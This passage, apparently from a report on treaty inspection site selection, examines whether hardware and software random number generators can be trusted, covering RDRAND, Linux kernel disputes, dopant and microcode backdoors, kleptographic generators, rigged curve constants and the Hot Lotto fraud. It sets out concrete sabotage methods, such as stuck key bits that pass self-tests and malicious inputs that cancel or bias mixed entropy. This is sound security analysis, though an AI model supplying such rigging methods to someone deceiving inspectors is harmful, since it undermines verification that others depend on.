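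The firm that reviewed Intel's Ivy Bridge generator concluded that the output was good enough to use directly for secret keys, but that "the most prudent approach is always to combine any other available entropy sources". Electronic Design's *Understanding Intel's Ivy Bridge Random Number Generator* (2012) likewise reports that the firm recommends the generator "without reservation" but still advises adding other sources when available.

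The review is good evidence that the design works, provided Intel built what it described. It could not rule out sabotage, because everything the reviewers examined came from Intel. *Randomness generation* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014) notes that three of the review's references are unpublished Intel documents.

Academics later checked the mathematics. In *A Provable-Security Analysis of Intel's Secure Key RNG*, Shrimpton and Terashima (2015) proved that RDRAND has a comfortable security margin under reasonable assumptions. Their guarantee for RDSEED becomes weak if an attacker can collect many outputs, though they doubt that this leads to a practical attack. They also found that the 2012 reviewers had wrongly assumed that the conditioner turns any input with 128 bits of entropy into nearly perfect output, which no method of this kind does. But Shrimpton and Terashima took their estimates of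 the noise source's quality from that review, so their results also depend on Intel's data.

### The dispute over Linux

Intel's generator was meant to help with a real problem, which is that many servers and small devices start up with almost no entropy. This shortage explains why Heninger's team found so many broken keys in 2012. That year David Johnston, one of the Intel engineers behind the generator, told programmers to "just use the output of the RDRAND instruction" wherever they needed a random number. Intel's current guide also suggests that programs can use the chip as their "exclusive source".

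Bernstein and Lange objected that a program with no other source of randomness has no good option when RDRAND reports a failure. It can keep trying and hang, ignore the failure and use a bad number, or stop doing cryptography.

Linux has its own generator in its kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel gathers entropy in a pool, partly from the timing of events inside the computer, and programs read random numbers from a special file called /dev/urandom. For a while, one of the kernel's internal functions instead returned RDRAND's output directly on chips that had the instruction. Ts'o ended this with the July 2012 patch, almost a year before the first Snowden stories. He thought it unlikely that the US government had paid Intel to plant a back door, but said "it's impossible for them to prove otherwise". After the patch, the kernel still mixed RDRAND's output into the pool, which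 gave nearly all the benefit without requiring anyone to trust Intel.

On 5 September 2013, reporters working on the Snowden documents revealed that the NSA had found ways into some encryption chips, in some cases "by working with chipmakers to insert back doors". That same day, Ts'o (2013) quoted the passage, which didn't name the chips, in reply to a proposed patch that would have let users configure where the kernel got its random bytes. He wrote that relying "solely and blindly" on a generator sealed inside a processor was a bad idea because nobody could audit it. Bhargava (2013), who had proposed the patch, conceded the next morning.

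Ts'o also said publicly that he was glad he had resisted pressure from Intel engineers to let /dev/random, the companion to /dev/urandom, rely on RDRAND alone. Bernstein (2013) reports in *Trojan hardware RDRAND* that Intel had for years pressed operating system makers to drop other sources of randomness. Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel, told Bernstein that Intel's advice to application programmers was not his doing; he had apparently been outvoted inside the company.

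Someone then started a petition for Linux to stop using RDRAND. It got only five signatures, but Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied. Linux Pro Magazine's *Linus Says No Backdoor in Linux* reprints his reply, which told the petitioner to read the code and learn some cryptography. Torvalds wrote that the kernel used RDRAND as one of many inputs, so RDRAND improved the pool even if it contained an NSA back door.

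The free operating system FreeBSD used to pass the output of Intel's and VIA's on-chip generators straight to programs. In late 2013, its developers decided to feed that output into Yarrow, a software generator that mixes several sources. Their reason, "we cannot trust", made a headline, which Cox (2013) discussed on a cryptography mailing list in *'We cannot trust' Intel and Via's chip-based crypto, FreeBSD developers say*. Cox also suspected that Intel's noise source had weaknesses.

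By 2018 the lack of entropy at startup was causing trouble again, because new Linux machines could hang while they waited to collect enough. Version 4.19 let whoever built the kernel choose to trust the processor's generator, which ends the wait. The Register's *Linux 4.19 lets you declare your trust in AMD, IBM and Intel* explains that Ts'o wanted to spare the kernel's developers having to say which companies and governments they trusted. The choice passed to the organisations that package Linux for users, such as Debian and Red Hat, though Ts'o doubted they would welcome it.

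In 2022 Jason Donenfeld, who had joined Ts'o as a maintainer, rewrote much of Linux's random number generator. It now combines all its sources using a more modern hash function, and it replaces its key after each request so that an attacker who copies its state can't recover earlier numbers. In the same year Linux began trusting the processor's generator by default. If an administrator turns this off at startup, the kernel still mixes in the chip's numbers but doesn't count them towards the entropy it needs, much as Kelsey had suggested in a 2013 message that Ts'o quoted.

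### If the maker is dishonest, why worry about one instruction?

Johnston responded to the suspicions in 2013, saying that nobody had pressured him to weaken the generator and that he had examined it himself with electron microscopes and tiny electrical probes. He agreed that using several sources was a good defence, but said that anyone able to subvert an Intel processor would have better targets, such as its microcode or the circuits that keep programs out of each other's memory. A subverted processor would handle every key and message anyway, so on this view it makes no sense to trust the rest of the chip but not its generator.

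Ts'o argues that the generator is much easier to rig unnoticed than the rest of the processor. In a 2018 message, he wrote that one engineer or a small group could not put a back door in the circuits that schedule instructions, because too many colleagues would have to know or routine tests would reveal a problem. The generator is a small, separate unit that already ends with AES, so replacing its noise with an encrypted counter would attract little attention. Ts'o (2014), in *Entropy Attacks!*, guessed that rigging the rest of the processor would take 10 to 100 times as many engineers, any of whom might turn out to be another Snowden. He gave no basis for these numbers, but the difference in scale is plausible.

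A saboteur who uses a chip to spy on memory also needs a way to get the stolen data out, and network traffic to an unknown address might reveal the spying. Random numbers could carry the data less conspicuously, because they leave the machine all the time, in nonces for example, and nobody expects to find a pattern in them.

Ts'o's argument assumes that the chip comes from a large commercial company whose employees might talk. He wrote that he would probably never use a processor from a company controlled by a Chinese general or a Russian oligarch. An inspecting party that accepts a chip from its host is relying on a similar supplier. The host might need only a few engineers, all with security clearances, to design a chip for choosing inspection sites at random, and the inspecting party could hardly count on one of them to speak up.

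### When mixing helps and when it fails

If x is a perfectly random string of bits and someone who knows nothing about x chooses another string z, then x ⊕ z is also perfectly random, even if z is all zeros or comes from an enemy. This is why adding a bad source to good ones does no harm, and why Torvalds was so confident.

The guarantee disappears if whoever chooses z knows x. In 2013 the kernel hashed its pool to get a value h, combined h with RDRAND's output by XOR, and released the result. A malicious RDRAND could read h from memory and return h ⊕ t, where t is whatever the attacker wants to come out:

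h ⊕ (h ⊕ t) = t

If h is 1011 and the attacker wants 0110, RDRAND returns 1101, since 1011 ⊕ 1101 = 0110, so the other sources have no effect on the output.

Hornby demonstrated this attack in late 2013 in *Prototyping an RDRAND Backdoor in Bochs*. Bochs is an emulator, a program that imitates a PC's processor, and Hornby rewrote its RDRAND instruction. Whenever the kernel called it, the new version found the half-finished output in memory and returned a value that would cancel it. /dev/urandom then repeatedly produced "PoC||GTFO!", the name of the journal that published the work. The attack worked on four versions of Linux. Ordinary programs that called RDRAND still got numbers that looked normal.

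Hornby did not claim that any real chip does this, but the demonstration showed that Torvalds's reply was incomplete. The kernel was safe from a back door like Ts'o's encrypted counter, which does not depend on the pool, but not from an instruction that reads memory. In December 2013 Ts'o changed the kernel to put RDRAND's output in at the start of the hash instead of adding it at the end. To control the whole result, a malicious chip would now have to find an input that hashes to a chosen value, which is infeasible.

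It can still control a few bits. On the cr.yp.to blog (2014), Bernstein considered a computer that hashes three sources, x, y and z, where z comes from a malicious device that can read x and y:

1. The device picks a random value r.
2. It computes H(x,y,r), the hash that the computer is about to compute.
3. If the result doesn't begin with 0000, it goes back to step 1.
4. It hands over r as its contribution z.

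This takes 16 tries on average, and the output begins with 0000 even though x and y were perfect. To avoid an obvious pattern, the device can use a secret key to choose a different four bits each time. Only someone with the key can then tell that anything is wrong.

An attacker who knows just the first four bits of the secret number used in each DSA or ECDSA signature can compute the signing key after a fairly small number of signatures. Bernstein recommended collecting entropy once, at startup, and deriving every later number from that seed, because each new addition of entropy gives a malicious source another chance to interfere. He also suggested reading the most suspect sources first and making the hash slow to compute.

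Ts'o was unimpressed, because each extra bit of control doubles the work, so weakening a 256-bit key to 128 bits would take 2¹²⁸ tries. He thought the NSA would get more for its money by corrupting someone at a company that issues web certificates.

That is a fair answer for encryption keys, but a selection of inspection sites is much easier to rig. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, 50 of them in violation, with ten visits per round, about 60% of possible draws miss every violation. A malicious chip that contributes last, after reading the other inputs, needs fewer than two tries on average to find a value that protects the host. With 200 sites in violation, it needs between nine and ten. The inspecting party would expect to catch the host 40% of the time in the first case and 89% in the second, but would almost never catch it in either. The chip needs no information about where the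 violations are, because its maker could program it to avoid 50 particular positions on the list and the host could put its violations there.

### Rigging the transistors

Hornby's malicious processor existed only in software. In August 2013 a team from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Germany showed how a saboteur could weaken a physical chip without adding any circuits to it. Chip makers dope silicon by adding traces of other elements to control how it conducts electricity. The team changed the doping of individual transistors so that a circuit would give a constant output whatever its input.

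Becker (2013), the lead researcher, explained in slides how to sabotage Intel's generator this way. The generator's final stage uses AES to encrypt a 128-bit counter under a 128-bit key, both of which should be unpredictable. The saboteur fixes every bit of the key and all but n bits of the counter, so the output depends on only n random bits, a number the saboteur chooses. With n = 32, the generator still passes NIST's standard set of statistical tests, because AES makes the output look random. But an attacker who knows the fixed bits has to try only about 4.3 billion possibilities, as with the cryptocurrency wallets that Milk Sad investigated.

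The change also has to get past the chip's self-test, since a generator with stuck bits gives the wrong answer to the test's fixed input. But the chip checks only a 32-bit checksum of the answer. Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist, explained in a comment under Schneier (2013), *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips*, that the saboteur can try different values for the stuck bits until the checksum matches. This takes about four billion tries, all done on a computer before any chip is made.

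The researchers expected their change to escape detailed optical inspection as well, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*. They worked on a design based on the published description, not on Intel's own chips. Schneier wrote that the NSA could persuade Intel to do such a thing, but that he had no idea whether it had. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues noted in the longer version of their paper, *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014), that nobody had yet reported hardware sabotage of this kind in practice.

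Metzger (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, took the study as further proof that makers should give users access to the raw noise. He didn't want to have to trust everyone in a long supply chain, though he wasn't accusing the designers. Raw noise alone would not expose this particular change, because the stuck bits come after the noise source, which works perfectly. As Weaver pointed out, testers would need to read the full output of the self-test instead of a 32-bit checksum.

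### Forged microcode

A saboteur may not need to tamper with a processor during manufacture. RDRAND depends on microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor that define how it carries out commands. Another commenter under Schneier's post suggested in 2013 that the NSA could send a malicious microcode update to chosen targets. Chips tested in a laboratory would not have the update, so they would behave as advertised.

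In 2025 researchers at Google showed that outsiders could do this to AMD's Zen processors. A processor is supposed to reject any update that its maker hasn't signed. Before checking the signature, it condenses the update to a short value, and it should be infeasible to find a second update with the same value. According to the Google team's account, quoted in Solar Designer (2025), AMD used a function called CMAC for this step. Anyone who knows CMAC's key can find such a second update, and every chip has to contain the same key.

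The researchers recovered the key from an old Zen 1 chip and recognised it as the example key printed in a NIST publication. AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4. With this key, the researchers could make their own public key that the processor accepted as AMD's, and then sign any microcode. They named the flaw EntrySign.

In February 2025, they published a first demonstration, an update that made RDRAND return 4 every time. The update also made RDRAND report failure through the carry flag, so that properly written programs would ignore the 4. An attacker would make it report success and return something less conspicuous, such as an encrypted counter.

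The attack requires high-level access to the machine, which is a serious obstacle for most criminals, but a host party that runs the selection generator already has that access. A processor loses its microcode updates when the power goes off, so the host could load a forged update before a draw and switch the machine off afterwards. Inspectors who examined the chip later would find nothing wrong.

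Google told AMD about the flaw in September 2024, and AMD sent a fix to computer makers that December. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists server processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. It warns that a complete repair needs new startup software from the computer's maker, so updating the operating system isn't enough.

### Zeros from AMD's Zen 5

AMD's processors also had a fault that nobody has suggested was deliberate. In October 2025 the company confirmed that the RDSEED instruction on its Zen 5 chips returned zero far too often while setting the carry flag to 1, which signals success. A program that checked the flag, as it should, would have taken the zero for a random number. AMD found that the fault affected requests for 16 or 32 bits but not for 64. It learned of the problem after someone posted it on the public Linux kernel mailing list.

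AMD suggested three stopgaps until it could supply new microcode: using only the 64-bit form, hiding RDSEED from software, or treating every zero as a failure and retrying. Kernel developers chose to hide it. A patch by Price (2025) made Linux check the microcode version at startup and report RDSEED as unavailable if the version was too old.

Donenfeld quoted AMD's third suggestion and asked, "You sure that's such a good idea?" He didn't explain his doubt. Discarding the occasional genuine zero is harmless in itself, and Intel's RDRAND never returns a 64-bit zero as a success. A better reason for caution is that a generator that wrongly reports success may have other faults.

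The patch soon caused problems on CachyOS, a version of Linux tuned for speed. CachyOS had compiled its programs on the assumption that every Zen 5 chip has RDSEED. Some of them failed to start when the kernel marked RDSEED as unavailable, and several users could no longer reach their desktops. A CachyOS developer asked the kernel team to exempt desktop and laptop chips, which didn't have new microcode yet.

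Thomas Gleixner, a senior kernel developer, refused, replying that desktop users need working cryptography as much as anyone and that an exemption would leave "a big hole". He saw only two real repairs, new microcode or changes to every program that uses RDSEED, and he considered the second impossible. Another developer said the choice was between a security bug and a broken boot. AMD released fixes for its main server chips at the end of October and for most of the others by the end of the year.

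Software could detect this fault because it received the zeros unchanged, so they must have entered after the last encryption step. If they had entered before that step, AES would have turned them into numbers that looked random.

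## Can tests, certification or inspection reveal a subverted generator?

Tests and inspections can reveal errors and clumsy sabotage, but none can rule out that someone holds a secret that predicts the generator's output. Statistical tests measure only the output. Known-answer tests check that a program follows its specification, but the specification may contain the back door. Reviewers who read the code or photograph the chip learn more, but only if the machine making the selection matches what they examined.

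### Statistical tests

The best-known test suite is NIST's, which has 15 tests. It typically takes a million bits of output and checks, for example, whether ones and zeros are about equally common. A Chinese standard has a very similar set.

Take Ts'o's example of a chip that uses AES to encrypt a counter under a key its maker knows. Suppose somebody found a practical test that this chip fails and truly random bits pass. The test would distinguish AES output from random bits without the key, and cryptographers would count that as breaking AES. Nobody has published such a test in the 25 years since NIST approved the cipher, so the chip passes everything that a tester could realistically run. (In principle, a tester could notice that AES under one key never produces the same 128-bit block twice, whereas random blocks start to repeat after about 2⁶⁴. Collecting that many would take about 300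 billion gigabytes of output.)

*SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* (Saarinen, 2022) points out that standard algorithms pass the 15 tests even when the seed isn't secret. So do several insecure generators that NIST included as examples in SP 800-22. One of them repeatedly squares a number modulo a 512-bit prime and releases the whole result, so anyone who sees one block can repeat the step to get the next. Its output is also biased, because the prime is only about 0.6 × 2⁵¹², which makes the first bit of each block 0 about 84% of the time. This adds only about 660 zeros in a million bits, and chance alone often moves the count by 500, so the suite doesn't seem to detect the bias. A good physical noise source, on the other hand, would usually fail, because raw noise is biased.

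NIST's *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues, 2010) warns that no set of tests can certify a generator absolutely. NIST (2022) decided to revise the document, partly to reject using the suite to assess cryptographic generators.

A more useful test is to restart the device many times and compare the first outputs, which can reveal a small seed. Debian's faulty generator had 32,767 possible streams, so about 210 restarts would have given an even chance of a repeat. For the same chance, a 32-bit seed would take about 77,000 restarts and a 40-bit seed about 1.2 million, which is feasible for a fast device. But a saboteur can defeat this test by storing a counter that survives restarts, so that no two starts are alike.

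Another test is to count the sites that inspectors have never visited. After 200 rounds of ten visits, a fair generator would have left about 134 of the 1,000 positions on the list unvisited, give or take 20, while the chip that always avoids 50 positions would have left about 164. At one round a month, this test would take almost 17 years. If the chip avoided a different 50 positions each round, chosen with a key that the host also knew, the count would look normal.

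### Known-answer tests and certificates

Saarinen recommends known-answer tests for checking that a program carries out a deterministic algorithm correctly, which statistical tests do badly. On the toy curve with Q = (5,1), the tester sets the state to 5 and expects the output 9. If an intruder had replaced Q with (6,3), the output would be 7 and the test would fail. The test would pass if the intruder had also replaced the stored answer, as the intruder at Juniper did.

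But the output is 9 whether or not anybody knows that d = 7. *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues, 2016) notes that when the back door is in the specification, every faithful implementation has it too. NIST accepted only the official points for FIPS validation of Dual EC, so a certificate confirmed that a product contained the constants that critics distrusted.

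Known-answer tests also use a fixed seed, so they don't measure the entropy of real seeds. They cover only the inputs that the tester tries, and a subverted device could recognise the published test inputs, answer them correctly and behave differently in normal use. A faulty product can also pass without being designed to deceive the tester. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS missed that the approved generator never ran.

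Saarinen wants laboratories to assess the noise source by modelling the physical process mathematically, predicting how the raw bits should be distributed and comparing the prediction with measurements. This requires access to the raw bits and works well when the manufacturer is honest, but a dishonest manufacturer could feed the test connection with an encrypted counter, adjusted to show the expected bias.

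### What a back door in the specification can do

Adam Young and Moti Yung began publishing on kleptography in 1996. *Cliptography* (Yung, Russell and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the science of stealing information "securely and subliminally" from cryptographic products that users can't look inside. "Securely" means only the thief can use the backdoor.

In *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* (2015), Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues proved that a generator with this kind of back door is equivalent to public-key encryption whose encrypted messages look random.

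It is easy to turn one into the other. The designer picks a secret number x and publishes the point X = xG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. From state s, the generator outputs sG and takes its next state from sX. The designer can multiply the output by x to get the next state, because

x(sG) = s(xG) = sX

This generator is simpler than Dual EC. With a suitable way of writing points as bits, its output also has no detectable bias, which the designer can prove under a standard assumption about elliptic curves. A back door therefore need not produce a bias like the one Gjøsteen found in Dual EC in 2006, which a more careful design would have avoided.

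Conversely, anyone can use such a generator to send secret messages. The sender transmits truly random bits for a 0 and the generator's output for a 1, and only someone with the secret can tell the two apart.

Nobody knows how to build public-key encryption from only hash functions or ciphers like AES. Degabriele and colleagues infer that a generator made only from such parts is less likely to contain a back door. Saarinen likewise advises reviewers to be suspicious of any public-key operation where an ordinary cipher or hash would do, a check that Dual EC would have failed.

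This reasoning applies only when reviewers can see everything except the designer's private key. A sealed chip that encrypts a counter needs only AES, because its key is hidden inside the chip.

The holder of d can use Dual EC's output to compute later numbers but not earlier ones. Degabriele and colleagues designed stronger back doors. In the simplest, each output is the generator's state, encrypted with the designer's public key. The state then advances by a function that only the designer can reverse. From any single output, the designer can recover the state, run it back to the start and compute every number in the sequence. Anyone else who steals the state can't compute earlier numbers, so the generator has the backtracking resistance that NIST wanted from Dual EC.

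Reseeding doesn't necessarily protect earlier numbers either. The same researchers built a generator that keeps a record of its state at each of the last k reseedings and hides encrypted copies in its output, so the designer can sometimes recover numbers from k reseedings ago. They also proved that the size of the generator's state limits how many earlier states the designer can recover, because the state has to hold the records.

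Past selections are public, so an inspecting party cares more about future ones, and reseeding does help protect those. If the generator takes in enough entropy hidden from the designer before every draw, the designer can't predict the draw. A predictable draw would often come out the same when testers reran the generator with different entropy, and they could notice this without knowing any secret. But this assumes that the device follows its specification and uses the entropy.

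### When hashing the output helps

The attack on Dual EC starts from an x-coordinate in the output, so hashing the output before releasing it stops the attack. Dodis and colleagues showed that this doesn't work in general. A designer who knows which hash function the users will apply can make the generator do the following:

1. Encrypt its state with the designer's public key, which gives a string of, for example, 500 bits.
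2. Generate a candidate output and hash it.
3. Release the candidate if the first bit of the hash matches the next bit of the encrypted string. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Each output takes two tries on average. After 500 outputs, the designer joins the first bit of each and decrypts the state. Those bits look random to anyone else. The method also works if users discard most of each output, as long as the designer knows in advance which part they will keep.

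The remedy is to hash each output together with a salt, a random string that somebody chooses after the designer has fixed the generator. While building the generator, the designer then can't know which candidates will hash to the right bit. The salt doesn't have to stay secret afterwards, even from the designer.

The proof relies on the generator's output looking random to everyone without the secret. Two runs from different seeds then almost never produce the same raw output, so even the designer has almost no chance of guessing a raw output. The hash of a value that nobody can guess looks random. The main version of the proof treats the hash as an ideal random function, which no real hash is. Encrypting the output with a key that later becomes public isn't enough, because the designer could decrypt it.

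A salted hash has to be computed outside the suspect device, since a device with access to the salt can again choose among candidate values. The seed also has to be unpredictable. If a chip encrypts a counter under a key its maker knows, the maker can compute the raw output, add the published salt and get the same hash as everyone else.

Users might instead combine several suspect generators. According to the abstract of *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs*, simple ways of combining them, including XOR, provably fail in the setting the paper studies.

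### Constants from public recipes

Deriving Q from the hash of a published string would have removed the suspicion about Dual EC, because trying many strings doesn't help a designer learn d. But public recipes protect less well against a designer who secretly knows of a weakness in, say, one elliptic curve in a million and wants one of those weak curves to become a standard.

Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, measured how easily this designer could succeed. Several standards compute a curve's coefficient by hashing a published seed and call the result "verifiably random". The team had no secret weakness to search for, so they tried seeds until they found a harmless pattern of similar rarity, a coefficient beginning with BADA55EC in hexadecimal, which occurs once in 2³² curves. For a 256-bit curve, this took less than 7 hours on 41 graphics processors.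 Anyone can check that the coefficient is the hash of the seed, but as the BADA55 Research Team (the same authors) explain on their website, this doesn't verify that the seed was chosen at random.

The German consortium Brainpool had tried to avoid unexplained seeds by using the digits of e. Cryptographers call such values nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers. Bernstein and colleagues counted how much freedom this leaves:

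| Choice in the recipe | Options they used |
| --- | --- |
| A constant such as π, e, √2 or cos(1), or its reciprocal | about 34 |
| Where to start reading the constant, and how to round it | about 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter | 9 |
| Length and byte order of the hash input | 12 |
| How to get the second coefficient from the first | 8 |

These options combine into about 880,000 recipes, or nearly 2²⁰. Each option is easy to defend. For example, a designer can justify the older SHA-1 hash as following Brainpool's standard, or SHA3-512 as the most secure choice available. This time the team wanted BADA55 to appear anywhere in a coefficient, which happens in about one in 131,000 curves. A few hours of computing produced several such recipes, and the team published one based on cos(1). Johannes Merkle, who had worked on Brainpool's curves, objected that π and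 e are far more prominent constants. The BADA55 Research Team's *BADA55 Crypto* reports that the team then published another curve, based on e, that also contained BADA55.

A public recipe also gives no protection unless someone tries it. The procedure in Brainpool's 2005 standard doesn't generate any of the standard's own curves below 512 bits. A later Brainpool document gave a procedure that does. Bernstein and colleagues found no earlier mention of the discrepancy.

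A selection procedure is also a recipe, which specifies the order of the site list, the hash function and how the random bits become site numbers. If the host can choose among plausible versions of the procedure after the random number is known, trying a few is often enough to find one that selects none of the sites in violation, as with the malicious chip that contributes last.

CryptoExperts' *Million Dollar Curve* proposed generating a curve from the results of many national lotteries in February 2016, so that no designer could choose the input. In a mailing-list reply, Bernstein (2016) pointed to an insider who had installed hidden software on the computer that held the random number generator for Hot Lotto, an American lottery. The prize was $14.3 million, and by Bernstein's account investigators caught him only because he hadn't realised that Iowa requires winners to identify themselves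 publicly. A host that rigged a selection of inspections would have no prize to claim, so it couldn't be caught that way.

### Reading the code

Reviewers can find a missing line or an unexplained constant in source code, although experts examined the faulty code in Debian and ScreenOS and missed the faults. Reviewers also need to know that the program in the machine came from the source they read. A compiler translates source code into the file that a computer runs, but compiling the same source twice often produces slightly different files because the files record details such as the time or folder names. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Two parties that distrust each other can then each compile the source and compare the results.

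Comparing separate builds of the software might have exposed the Juniper intruder's change. If Bloomberg's sources are right that the hackers altered Q on a server where Juniper prepared its releases, a build from an untouched copy of the source would have produced a different file. The comparison would not have exposed a change to the source that everyone shared.

Reproducible builds also don't expose a subverted compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that puts a back door into a login program and into every new copy of itself, leaving no trace in the source code of either. Two parties using it would get the same compromised file. They can test for this by rebuilding the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler.

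Reviewers who don't have the source code can reverse-engineer the finished program, and AI tools have made this much easier. Hobbyists now use AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, which used to take teams of volunteers years. The work suits AI agents because they can automatically check their result against the original. An inspecting party could rebuild a selection program's source in the same way, then compile it and check whether it matches the file the host supplied. The party could probably repeat this for every update. Reverse engineering would reveal an extra password or a replaced Q, but not whether anyone knows d.

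### Looking at the chip

For hardware, the closest equivalent is to compare a chip with its design file. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, which the industry labels by size in nanometres (nm). Moos had designed the chips, so the team had the original files. The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so Moos made ten small changes to each chip's file instead. Some changes made it look as if a saboteur had replaced filler in the chip with a logic cell, a tiny block of circuitry. Others made it look as if one kind of cell had replaced another.

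The other researchers didn't know what Moos had changed. They ground and etched away the back of each chip, took thousands of images with an electron microscope and lined them up with the design file. One program looked for electrical contacts where there should have been only filler. Another compared each cell with others with the same label.

| Generation | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
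| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The analysis took another two to five hours per chip. The three changes the team missed were all replaced cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that one speck can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. A cleaner room and a better microscope might therefore improve the results. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, a follow-up paper, points out that the study couldn't separate the effect of smaller cells from that of poorer images.

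These results are encouraging for an inspecting party, since a person could check a few hundred false alarms in a day or two. But the examination destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only other chips from the same batch, not the one that will be used. The images show the layer with the logic cells, so a change to the wiring above might not appear. The doping change that Becker's team described in 2013 might not appear either, because it doesn't change the shape of any cell.

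Puschner and colleagues also assume that the original design has no back doors and that any sabotage happens in the factory or in transit. If the host party designed the chip, it could put a back door in the design file, and the images of the chip would match the file perfectly. The inspecting party would have to understand the whole design as well as compare the chip with it.

Even if a perfect image shows that a chip's design is sound, it can't show which microcode update the chip was running during the draw, because updates are lost when the power goes off. The forged AMD update, for example, changed no transistors. Parties could avoid this problem by using a simple chip that has no updatable instructions. A draw of ten sites needs only about 100 random bits, so an older 65 nm chip, which is easier to image, would be fast enough.

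## What can a treaty party do if it supplies the code or chip that selects inspections?

A host party that supplies the selection generator can rig it to predict where inspectors will go next. An inspecting party that supplies it can steer visits to places that interest its intelligence services and present the choices as random. Even if nobody has tampered with the generator, either side can claim that the other has, and use the claim to reject a result it dislikes.

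### What foreknowledge is worth to the host

In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 declared sites are in violation, and inspectors make ten visits in each of five rounds. With a sound random number generator, they catch the host about 92% of the time. Suppose the host can clean up a site, or pause work there, once it knows inspectors are coming.

In the first case, the host supplies a generator with Debian's fault, which takes one of 32,767 possible seeds before the first round and never reseeds. When the parties publish the first ten sites, the host tries seeds until one gives the same ten. The chance that a wrong seed also fits is about one in 8 × 10¹⁸. The host then knows which sites will be selected in the other four rounds. The inspectors' chance of catching the host cheating over five rounds drops to 40%, which is their chance in the first round alone, or to zero if the host starts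 cheating only after that round.

This takes the host very little work. Ten random visits include an average of 0.5 violating sites, so over the four later rounds the host would have to clean up only about two of its 50 violating sites. Cheating also becomes worthwhile for a much smaller gain. When the chance of detection was 92%, the gain from undetected cheating had to be more than about 12 times the loss from getting caught, but at 40% it only has to be more than about two-thirds of that loss.

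Even round one is less safe than it looks if the inspectors announce their destinations one at a time. The expected number of wrong seeds that would produce any three particular sites is

32,766 × (10 × 9 × 8) / (1000 × 999 × 998) ≈ 0.02

so the third announcement usually gives away the seed, and with it the other seven sites. Only the first three visits can then surprise the host, and the chance that one of those three finds a violation is 14%.

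Using a new seed for every round would remove most of the advantage, even if each seed still had only 15 bits. The host could list all 32,767 possible selections in advance and put its violations at the 50 positions that come up least often, but this would only lower the chance of detection in one round from 40% to about 37%. Announcing the sites one at a time would still let the host work out the seed. All of this assumes that the host can't see or choose the seed, and a host that also runs the machine may not need to search for it.

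If the program discards the unused part of each block, the site lists reveal too little output for a host to use d, the secret number behind Dual EC. Checkoway and colleagues put the practical minimum at about 26 bytes from a single block, roughly twice what an ordered list of ten sites reveals.

The danger comes from the audit, because the parties may publish the raw random number behind a selection so that everyone can check it. If that number is 32 bytes of Dual EC output, like the nonces Juniper's firewalls sent out, the host can compute every later selection within seconds. Publishing only the 13 or so bytes used in the draw would prevent the host from using the back door.

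The holder of d can run the generator forwards but not backwards, so the host should be unable to predict round one unless it has seen earlier output. It could see such output if it demonstrates the generator to the inspecting party by printing a page of raw numbers, or if the generator also makes serial numbers for the inspectors' seals or nonces for their communications. If nobody then reseeds the generator before the first draw, the host can predict round one.

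A closed chip that encrypts a counter is worse still, because if the host knows the key and the counter's starting value, it can compute all five selections before the first round without seeing any output.

| What the host supplies | What it has to see first | Chance of catching it in five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sound generator | No amount of output helps | 92% |
| One Debian-like seed for all rounds | One published selection | 40%, or zero if it waits a round |
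| Dual EC, with only site lists published | The lists reveal too little | 92% |
| Dual EC, with 32 raw bytes published each round | One raw number | 40%, or zero if it waits a round |
| A chip with a known key and counter | Nothing | Zero |

Some violations are hard to hide however much notice the host has, and the zeros in the table don't apply to those. But a host that can see several rounds ahead has much more time to prepare than the 120 hours of notice that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives ordinary plants. With one round every three months, it would have up to a year. The inspectors would then make 50 visits and find nothing, just as they would if the host were honest.

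### The Hot Lotto code

An insider has done something similar with lottery draws. Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association and wrote software for its random number generators. In 2017 he confessed to rigging draws in Iowa, Colorado, Wisconsin, Kansas and Oklahoma between 2005 and 2011.

His code interfered with the generator on only three dates in the year, and only if the date fell on one of two weekdays and the draw took place after a certain hour. The program then used a seed he could predict, which limited the draw to a small set of results he could work out in advance. His brother and a friend helped him collect the prizes.

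When a jury first convicted Tipton in 2015, prosecutors thought he had installed a self-erasing program on the machine shortly before the draw. Investigators later found the real code on a machine from Wisconsin. A testing company had certified the system, though accounts differ on whether it contained the extra code at the time. Even if it did, testing the output would probably have missed it. A tester who ran the machine on a random day would have had about one chance in 426 of picking a day when the code could act, and would also have needed the right hour. Someone who read the program would have been much more likely to notice three unexplained dates.

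A host that supplied a selection generator could write code that behaves properly with every list of sites except one that contains a mark, such as two particular entries in reverse alphabetical order. This trigger would be harder to test for than a date, because testers can set a clock forward to the day of the draw but can't feed the machine the real list before the host declares it.

### When the inspecting party aims its visits

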